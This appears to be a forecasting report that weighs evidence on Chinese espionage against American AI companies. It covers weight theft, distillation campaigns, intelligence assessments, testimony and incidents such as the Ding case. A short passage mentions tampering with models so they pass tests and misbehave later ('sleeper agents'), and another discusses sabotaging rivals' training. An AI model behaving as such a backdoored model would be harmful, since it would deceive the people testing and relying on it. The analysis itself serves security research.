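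All this assumes that China gets only one chance. Banerjee also raises that possibility, but wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard. Participants in one of Dean's polls put the chance that the American government would notice a theft within a month at 47%. Suppose this is the chance that anyone ever notices, and that China can try again next year if nobody does. Acting now is then worth 0.7 plus 53% of the value of next year's attempt. Waiting is better only if next year's chance of success is above about 50%, compared with 23% if China gets only one chance. If nobody would ever notice, acting now wouldn't hurt next year's attempt, and China should try to steal both models.

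Lasting hidden access can therefore remove the dilemma of whether to steal now or wait, but only if that access survives a theft. China's spies in AI 2027 don't fully achieve this, because OpenBrain notices the theft at once. They still make waiting much safer for China, since they can report which model is worth taking and warn of a coming lockdown.

Recruiting an employee or two costs little compared with a top-priority operation, so a government that sees only a 10% chance that AI will be decisive might recruit them now and decide later whether to steal the weights. Someone watching only for an order to steal would miss years of preparation.

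### Cheaper ways to catch up

China can get much of what it wants without stealing any weights. In their September warning, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. Chinese companies can also hire people who know American methods. Companies can do both without a government order, and both are less provocative than a state breaking into an American company.

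Free Chinese models have also become very good. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, matched models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Kimi K3, another downloadable model, came out in July and ranked fourth of 189 in one independent comparison, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese essay on the state of AI. The essay also puts GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws, which weakens the motive to steal Mythos 5 for hacking.

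SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The American model Claude Fable 5 scored 163, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score had risen by at least a point a month from about 142 in January 2025, so the five-point gap was at most about five months of progress. The gap hasn't closed steadily. It fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025.

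The main objection to these comparisons is that they leave out the models most worth stealing. The Cipher Brief argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models, including those companies build to automate AI research or produce training data. Chinese companies can't distill a model without access to its answers. If an American company has an internal model six months ahead of anything it sells, and Chinese companies release their best models immediately, a public gap of five months is a real gap of eleven. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the real gap smaller.

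SCSP also cautions that test scores can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering. If Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation and American companies manage to stop it, the Chinese companies would fall behind. Stolen weights would then be more valuable to them, which could lead to an earlier theft.

### Old models and scarce chips

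A stolen model starts to go out of date immediately, but how much this matters depends on what the thief wants it for. If the model speeds up AI research, the thief can use it to build something better before it becomes obsolete. If it finds a flaw in a power company's software, the flaw stays useful until someone fixes it. If the aim is to study a rival's system, the copy stays useful for as long as the rival keeps using the same version. Obsolescence most weakens the case for stealing a model for ordinary commercial use, because customers would soon want its successor.

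China's shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert interviews, describes China as significantly behind the United States in computing power and data centers. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (红旗文稿, 2026), a set of essays in a Party magazine, Yang Jianlei acknowledges that China still depends on others for high-end training chips.

But a shortage of training chips is also a reason to steal weights, because the thief can skip the training. A country with enough chips to run a model but too few to train one would gain more from theft than a country with enough to do both.

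The Cipher Brief adds that China could distill a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did when it transferred its R1 model's reasoning abilities to smaller models. This would get around some of the shortage, though researchers would still lack chips for experiments. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that a theft would let China take the lead, but it casts much less doubt on whether a stolen model would help Chinese hackers.

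### What exposure would cost

Banerjee argues that a state would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a frontier American model, and thinks a government is therefore unlikely to publish a stolen model. The developer could easily recognize its own model if a thief released it or sold access to it. The developer would have much less evidence of the theft if a government used the model only inside a research center or an intelligence agency.

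China's hacking record suggests that it often accepts the risk. The Cipher Brief mentions breaches of Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies. The telecommunications breaches were so serious that officials recommended that Americans switch to encrypted messaging. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would reduce the risk further.

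Still, stealing a model that American leaders considered decisive might provoke a much stronger response than those breaches did. In AI 2027, the American retaliation does little immediate harm only because China has already isolated its main AI site. A country whose AI industry was still spread across many companies would have more to lose. China may also have more to lose diplomatically than it did a year ago. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A theft discovered during those talks could easily end them. That risk gives China a reason to delay, or to take more care not to get caught.

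The risk of exposure should deter Russia and North Korea less because they are already under heavy sanctions and have less to lose from another round. But they also have less to gain from stealing a model.

### Sabotage

If China caught up, it would have little reason to copy American models but, Thiergart argues, more reason to sabotage them. Once AI does much of the important work in AI research, progress could speed up so much that a delay of days or weeks might decide who wins. If the two countries were level at that point, each would gain a lot by damaging the other's models, even slowly and in ways that are hard to detect. Algorithmic secrets stolen earlier would help, because an attacker who knows how a company works can target the damage better. Other countries with strong cyber forces would still have their own reasons to attack.

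The Cipher Brief describes a related danger, that China might try to tamper with American models for defense or infrastructure so that they appear harmless in tests and misbehave later. Researchers have built such "sleeper agent" models.

Dean's figures suggest that sabotage mostly helps the country that is already ahead. In them, American sabotage slows DeepCent's AI research by 40% by December 2027, while Chinese sabotage slows OpenBrain's by only 5%. Respondents to one of Dean's polls estimated that, for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months, American AI would have to manage hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those Chinese AI could manage.

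On that estimate, two equally capable countries wouldn't achieve much by sabotaging each other, which counts against Thiergart's argument. But the poll had only about ten respondents and covered a three-month contest. One well-timed attack that ruined an important training run might achieve more.

AI companies could therefore become top-priority targets without any state wanting a copy of their weights. In that case, a forecast of a top-priority operation against an AI company would be right even though a forecast of theft would be wrong.

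### What China's leaders seem to believe

Whether Beijing would value a stolen model at $5 billion or $100 million depends on what its leaders think AI will do. The most striking recent evidence of their views comes from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to Table.Media's *National security* (2026), people generally treat its articles as political guidance for the Party.

On November 16, the journal published an essay on AI governance by Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in an excerpt, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors probably did not regret publishing it.

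jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase can also mean "intelligence burst", a looser term that doesn't imply AI rapidly improving itself.

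The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay recommends that countries leave industry room to experiment and make full use of AI in the real economy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. It also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Someone arguing for such an organization has a reason to stress dangers that no country can handle alone. The passage shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion is acceptable in the Party's main journal, but not that China's leaders expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage from one.

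Fear of AI might even make theft less attractive. An official who took the warning seriously could hesitate to let a stolen American model run China's AI research, because nobody in China would know how well its developer had controlled it. But the same official might still want a copy to study.

Beijing sounded quite different two months earlier, in September. When warnings that AI could destroy humanity spread in the United States, China rejected them as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which describes social disorder as Beijing's more immediate fear. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that Beijing saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already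 been preparing for some of the same risks.

Chen's views matter more than most because the Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian spy agency. Chen's April article listed the technology contest between great powers as one of six kinds of threat to China, alongside terrorism, separatism and foreign subversion. In September Chen warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026). Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) likewise argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from preserving Party control. These concerns give a spy chief good reason to watch AI closely, but many of them are about what AI could do inside China, and stolen American weights wouldn't help much with that.

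More broadly, Sheehan thinks China's leaders care mostly about using AI throughout the economy. In Thompson's interviews, Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", is about adding AI to areas such as manufacturing and science. Americans debating AI treat each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's leaders haven't assumed that AI development is heading toward AGI. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give any country a decisive strategic advantage.

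Yang's essay fits this reading. It describes AI as ultimately a new tool of production. Yang warns that fear of machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic mistakes, and expects China to benefit from its power supply, its complete range of industries and its millions of manufacturers, which give AI developers many real problems to work on.

A government that thinks this way needs models that are cheap and good enough for factories, and it already has them. It has little reason to order a top-priority operation for a model that is five months ahead. But Sheehan also says that AI is by far the technology that China's leaders care about most. They wouldn't need to believe in superintelligence to order a standard operation, as long as it had a good chance of success.

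Chinese AI companies seem more ambitious than their government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that these companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. A leaked transcript of a private meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another Chinese company, wants its next model to train itself entirely, but has the impression that these companies are coming to believe in AGI and not yet in superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and other contact with the physical world. If they tell officials the same thing, the officials may not see much value in stealing a language model.

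Chinese officials would ask company founders what a stolen model was worth, though founders don't give orders to spies. Chorzempa says the founders see themselves as fast followers who can build on what American companies have already worked out. That strategy depends on seeing what the leaders are doing. If American companies stop selling access to their best models, Chinese companies will have much less to follow, and the founders' advice to Beijing could change quickly.

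## What intelligence agencies and officials say

U.S. intelligence agencies study what foreign leaders want and publish some of their conclusions each March in an Annual Threat Assessment. Current and former officials say more in Congress and to reporters. They describe spying on AI companies as a present threat, but don't give a year in which model weights will become a top priority.

### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

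The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American spy agencies. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and restated China's goal.

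| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's aim | Become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Become the global AI leader by 2030 |
| How China pursues it | For technology in general: investment, buying and stealing intellectual property, hacking, recruitment, international collaboration and evading sanctions | For AI: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and global partnerships |
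| Theft | "Hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from companies on three continents | No mention of stolen AI technology |
| Model weights | No mention | No mention |
| Date for targeting weights | None | None |

The 2025 figures on theft have little to do with frontier models. The agencies mention the hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data in a paragraph on AI, but they don't say what the files contained. Dean estimates that the weights of a single frontier model are larger than all of that data. The agencies also say that as many as 80% of American economic espionage cases involved Chinese entities, but that figure only goes up to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

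The 2026 assessment gave AI more prominence but no longer mentioned theft from AI companies. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme of the new edition. When Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the House Intelligence Committee, she repeated the 2030 goal but didn't mention such theft (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

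The agencies were probably still worried about theft. Gabbard explained that the new edition followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, which may be why it dropped a general passage on how China acquires technology. Outside critics also thought the agencies were holding back. Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the agencies hedged on specific cyber operations already under way.

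China hopes to lead in AI by 2030, but that date is not a forecast of theft. The agencies' 2026 list of how China hopes to get there doesn't include stealing models. They describe China as driving the adoption of AI at home and abroad, much as Sheehan does. If China did plan to use stolen weights to lead by 2030, it would need them well before then. A top-priority operation that took several years would have to start soon, if it hasn't already.

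Both editions focus on the coming year, so a theft that the agencies expected in 2028 might not appear in either. But the 2026 edition also projects how many missiles will threaten the United States in 2035, and it states that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. So the agencies will sometimes publish a judgment about what Beijing has decided and when it might act. They have published no such judgment about model weights, either because they don't know or because they don't want to show that they do.

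In the 2025 edition, the agencies considered China more cautious than Russia, Iran and North Korea about harming its economic and diplomatic image by being too aggressive. A cautious government might still steal through quiet, routine operations but hesitate over a theft that could cause a crisis. China's caution has limits, since the same edition describes Chinese hackers preparing to attack critical infrastructure.

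In the 2026 edition, the agencies also describe North Korean IT workers who use false credentials to get hired, as part of a program focused on evading sanctions, stealing money and filling gaps in North Korea's weapons programs. The false identities among Anthropic's job applicants are therefore limited evidence of attempts to steal its model weights, since some of those applicants may have mainly wanted a salary.

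### The July 2026 hearing

On July 21, 2026, four former officials testified to the House Intelligence Committee about threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing as part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, so AI was only one of the topics.

The clearest claim about Chinese intentions came from Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush who now runs a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes him as saying that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) would today be "looking at frontier model companies". He had just acknowledged that foreign spies would always want the secrets of American intelligence agencies. He therefore counted AI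 companies among the most wanted targets but didn't rank them first, and he didn't distinguish model weights from the companies' other secrets.

The others talked more about American weaknesses:

- H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". After 2001, the fight against terrorism took resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.
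- Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, said that foreign spies now had a broader range of targets, especially private companies. Buchanan also criticized the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China.
- Seth Jones, formerly of US Special Operations Command, said that many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. In written testimony, Jones, in *25 Years After 9/11*, adds that Chinese hackers target companies and universities so that China can skip the slow research behind new technologies.

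The evidence for the claim about AI companies was thin. Defense One mentions earlier thefts of data on military aircraft and accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models, but it cites no case in which a spy took a model's weights. Jones's most recent example of Chinese espionage is John Rogers, a former adviser at the Federal Reserve. Defense One's headline states as fact that spies are targeting AI labs. Cilluffo's remark, however, reads more like an inference about what a sensible Chinese spy chief would want, and outside analysts make the same inference without access to secrets.

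It is a good inference, and Cilluffo may have had stronger grounds for it that he could not discuss in an open hearing. But all four witnesses had left their government posts. Buchanan, the most recent to leave, served in an administration that ended in January 2025, before models had many of the abilities that now make their weights valuable.

The government's actions suggest less alarm. Defense One reports that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but hadn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum computing research. If the agencies had shown the White House strong evidence of a top-priority operation against AI companies, AI would probably have received at least as much protection as quantum computing. Governments are often slow, though, and by July the delay may have been only a matter of months.

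### Where the claim of stolen weights comes from

The company Gladstone AI makes a much stronger claim, that states already steal weights regularly. For its report *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed over 100 people in 12 months, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers, special forces operators, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab.

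The claim about weights comes from an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, in which company insiders told the Harrises that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The 2025 report repeats the claim but doesn't name the companies, models or states, or explain how the insiders knew. One researcher repeated a workplace joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. The joke shows what employees believed about the company's security, but the researcher was also guessing about the spying.

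According to a footnote, public cases have since justified the insiders' concerns: phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and a breach of Microsoft's cloud service. These cases support the general claim that Chinese spies are interested in American technology companies, but none involves stolen model weights.

Many of the hundred interviews can support the conclusion that theft would be easy, but only a few could show that it has happened. A special forces operator can judge whether a data center is easy to break into, and an engineer at an AI company may know that access to the weights is loosely controlled, but neither would normally know whether China has a copy. The Harrises redacted parts of their report, so they may have spoken to people who would know, but readers can't check.

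In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI agenda. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) says that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier model weights, and cites the Gladstone report. He uses the present tense, but the insiders had made their statements at least two years earlier. The testimony and the report rely on the same insiders, so they are not independent evidence.

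Other parts of Mahmood's testimony make regular theft look less likely. Mahmood puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and argues that distillation may explain why the gap has stayed steady. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Companies that had the weights wouldn't need to do this. Chinese intelligence might have the weights and be keeping them from the companies, perhaps to hide the theft, but then the stolen weights would be doing little to help China catch up.

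Mahmood also points out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions got their first degree in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. This gives China a way to pressure some employees, but it isn't evidence that any particular employee has been pressured or that the aim would be to get model weights.

### What Mahmood expects China to do later

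Mahmood lists distillation, recruiting insiders and hacking among the methods China uses now. Methods it might adopt include sabotaging the training of American models, and theft with much greater state support.

The argument for the second group starts from the 2030 goal. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. That power is also split among many companies, so they can't compete fairly. As the race intensifies "in the next few years", China may therefore pool its chips and researchers in a national project. Its spies and hackers would then work closely with that project, and their thefts and sabotage would become more sophisticated.

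This is close to *AI 2027*, where nationalization begins about half a year before the theft. Mahmood offers modest evidence that nationalization has actually begun. China pays up to half of the power costs of some large data centers and reportedly gives businesses vouchers for computing time. Governments often subsidize industries without taking them over, and a country could do both of these things without being interested in stolen models.

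The argument also assumes that a state-run project would make theft more likely. Such a project would make a stolen model easier to use, because one organization would have the chips to run it. But Chinese intelligence doesn't need a state-run project to steal weights, and could give them to whichever company it trusted.

Mahmood's testimony isn't an independent official forecast. Mahmood praises Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for recognizing the importance of security early, so their agreement is unsurprising. The Gladstone report also draws on the essay. A member of Congress who heard from Mahmood and read both documents might think that three sources had reached the same conclusion independently.

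### The NSA's request to pause research

The best recent evidence of how the American government values the companies' work came in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarizes a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The *Times* relied on unnamed sources, and by December 4 neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story.

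*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reports that the agency was worried because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, which interstice (2026), who reposted the article on LessWrong, found more interesting.

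The request shows that the NSA considers some of this work important enough to interfere with two of the country's leading companies. It is good evidence for the first of the five events that a forecast may date, which is that something the companies have is now valuable enough to justify a large operation. The NSA breaks codes itself, so it is unusually well placed to judge what such work would be worth to a rival service.

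The valuable thing here is mainly a set of findings. A mathematical method may fit on a few pages, so a spy could take it without stealing the weights. The weights would matter too if a stolen model could rediscover the method, but the thief would need a lot of computing power to do that.

The request is even weaker evidence of what China is doing. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work, but he doesn't report an attempt. The NSA could have made the same request even if it had never worried about spies, because a company might publish a dangerous result by mistake or the NSA might want such methods for itself. Limiting the work to a small team would reduce the risk from careless researchers as much as the risk from foreign spies.

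VandeHei writes that the secret held for months. Reporters didn't have the story, but Chinese intelligence wouldn't have announced it if it had found out. Since December, anyone has been able to read which companies have the findings and how seriously the NSA takes them. If Chinese intelligence hadn't already ranked that work among its top targets, the publicity gave it a reason to reconsider.

### How much officials know, and what they want

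The main reason to trust officials over outside forecasters is that officials may see intercepted messages or reports from agents in China. Outsiders can estimate when a model will be worth stealing, but only intelligence of this kind could show that a government has ordered the theft.

Officials may know much less about what happens inside American companies. The Gladstone report notes that American agencies don't spy on American companies, while China does, so the Chinese government may at times know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest advances. One former researcher told the Harrises that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". If a company doesn't detect a theft, or doesn't report it, the government can learn of it only through intelligence on China.

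Officials also publish little of what they know, since doing so could expose their sources. They sometimes choose to be specific, as when three agencies named six Chinese companies in their September warning about distillation. But they have nearly always stated their conclusions about the theft of model weights without giving the evidence.

This makes the agencies' silence hard to interpret. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 50% chance that China has already ordered a top-priority operation against an AI company. Suppose also that the agencies would have a 30% chance of mentioning the operation in a public assessment if it existed, and a 10% chance of wrongly warning of one if it didn't. Their silence would then lower the probability from 50% to about 44%, while a warning would raise it to 75%.

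A warning from someone who wants more spending on counterintelligence is weaker evidence, because that person would probably give it anyway. If they would warn Congress 90% of the time when China had ordered the operation and 70% of the time when it hadn't, the warning raises the probability that China ordered it from 50% to only 56%.

Several of the people quoted here had policy goals. The witnesses in July argued for more resources to protect AI companies. Mahmood asked Congress to consider giving $50–100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government office that tests AI models and had received $30 million in total since 2023. Mahmood also proposed giving the Department of War power to set security standards for every American AI lab. The Harrises were describing how to build a government-backed superintelligence project. People who believe a threat is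 serious will naturally ask for money to counter it, so these requests don't make them wrong, but the requests can't serve as evidence for the threat either.

StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* quotes Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, on the 2025 assessment. Liu said that the United States had long "hyped up" the threat from China as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony. Liu attacked the agencies' motives without answering any particular charge or mentioning AI companies. The response adds little evidence about whether China is stealing model weights, because its government would say the same thing either way.

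### A present threat and a future date

Officials say the threat is already here, while Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* put the decisive theft in a future year. Much of this difference comes from the officials' jobs. A counterintelligence officer has to stop a spy from being hired, which may happen years before the spy takes anything, so the officer already sees recruitment as a threat. Officials also tend to talk about AI technology in general, including algorithmic secrets. Outside analysts, too, thought those secrets were at risk as early as 2024.

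The two views don't conflict if officials mean standard operations (OC4) and the forecasters mean top-priority ones (OC5). The MSS could have had a hundred people targeting American AI companies in 2026 and still not assign a thousand until 2028. Cilluffo's remark fits that history well, but it would also fit if the larger operation had already begun or if it never happens.

National security professionals interviewed for the Gladstone report described how surveillance of an American lab could lead to theft. In their account, China sees that the lab is getting noticeably close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, sabotages the lab and gives the technology to its own leading companies. For this to work, China must already be watching the lab, so the threat is present. But the most important theft depends on the lab reaching a certain level of capability, as it does in the outside forecasts,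 so its expected date changes whenever forecasts of AI progress change.

The insiders' claim of regular theft is harder to reconcile with the forecasts. It is compatible with Aschenbrenner's view that weights mattered little in 2024, because a state might steal something of modest value if doing so took little enough effort. But if states were already stealing leading models' weights by early 2024, the security professionals at the FAR.Labs workshop that November were predicting something that had already happened. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* would then be remarkable mainly for the model's value. Forecasters who treat the first theft as a future event must think the insiders were mistaken, and no public evidence has yet shown that the insiders were right.

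## Known espionage against AI companies up to December 2026

Enough is public about several incidents at American AI companies to ask what the intruders got and whether a government was behind them. RAND didn't classify any of these incidents, so the classifications in the table's last column are approximate, based on how many people seem to have taken part and what access they had.

| Incident | What the intruder got | Evidence of state direction | Closest attacker class |
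|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | None reported | OC2 |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Thousands of pages on chips and AI data centers | A judge found too little to convict him of espionage | OC3, as an insider |
| Distillation by Chinese companies, since late 2024 | Billions of tokens of exchanges with American models | Government "likely" aware | OC3, but a poor fit |
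| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | Perhaps some conversations | Saudi contacts alleged, but no spying charge | OC3, as an insider |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Salary records, meeting notes and staff chat | None; Cathedral is an American startup | OC2 or OC3 |

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries a *New York Times* report, adds that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The hacker may therefore have learned algorithmic secrets, but didn't get model weights.

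Fortune (2024) reports no suspected link between the hacker and a foreign government. This is limited evidence that no state was involved, because OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). The company therefore did not have help from the agencies best able to recognize a foreign intelligence service's work. The OC2 label is also limited evidence, because a state's hacker would try to look like someone working alone.

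OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion in April 2023. The public found out 15 months later, in July 2024, after two people who knew about the incident spoke to the *Times*.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied over 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, and included chip blueprints. They did not contain a model, but they would help someone build the machines for training a frontier model.

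Ding wanted the stolen material for business. A young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him when the thefts began, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

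In August, seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He found the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not suggest a top-priority operation.

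In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

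The trial is fairly good evidence that nobody in Chinese intelligence sent Ding, unless prosecutors were holding back classified evidence. They had a strong reason to show the jury a Chinese handler if they had found one, and after 11 days of trial the judge saw no sign of any. An acquittal alone would be weaker evidence, because it only means that the proof fell short of a criminal standard, and forecasters can use evidence that doesn't meet that standard.

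The United States still treats the theft as serious. In October the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. The sanctions law applies to those who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government ordered it, so the sanctions don't reinstate the finding that Chhabria rejected.

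Ding also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government and wrote that he would help China gain internationally competitive computing power. On this evidence, Ding approached the state for support. Such programs can attract stolen technology without anyone choosing a target, and this one was open to him before China's leaders had shown much interest in frontier models. The Gladstone report of 2025 cited a Google engineer's theft to support its insiders' claims about states, but since the acquittal the case supports those claims much less.

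### The distillation campaigns

The largest known effort to copy American models relied on exchanges with the models rather than on taking their weights. In an advisory of September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the six companies behind it as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies counted millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, totaling billions of tokens.

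The six companies targeted recent models and the abilities that make frontier models valuable, mainly reasoning, software engineering and working as an agent. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came within five points of Fable 5 on SCSP's index.

This shows strong demand. If Chinese intelligence stole a frontier model, at least six companies would be eager to use it. But the distillation alleged in the advisory is very different from the theft of weights by a state. Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, and as a cheaper substitute for theft, it may even reduce demand for them.

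The advisory is also cautious about Beijing's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about a practice that helps its industry and allow it without having ordered it. Proof of state tasking would be something like an order, a budget or an intelligence officer running the accounts. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it is well placed to find such proof. The advisory claims only awareness, which suggests that the NSA hadn't found any, though it might also have been protecting a source.

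Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't released until August and September 2025. R1 came out that January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The error doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

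RAND designed its classes for a different kind of attacker. The closest match is OC3, which includes industrial spies, but these companies mostly used American developers' commercial services in breach of the terms of service.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. Nine days later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since 2025. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting conversations.

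The evidence for a Saudi government role is circumstantial. Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son flew home in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

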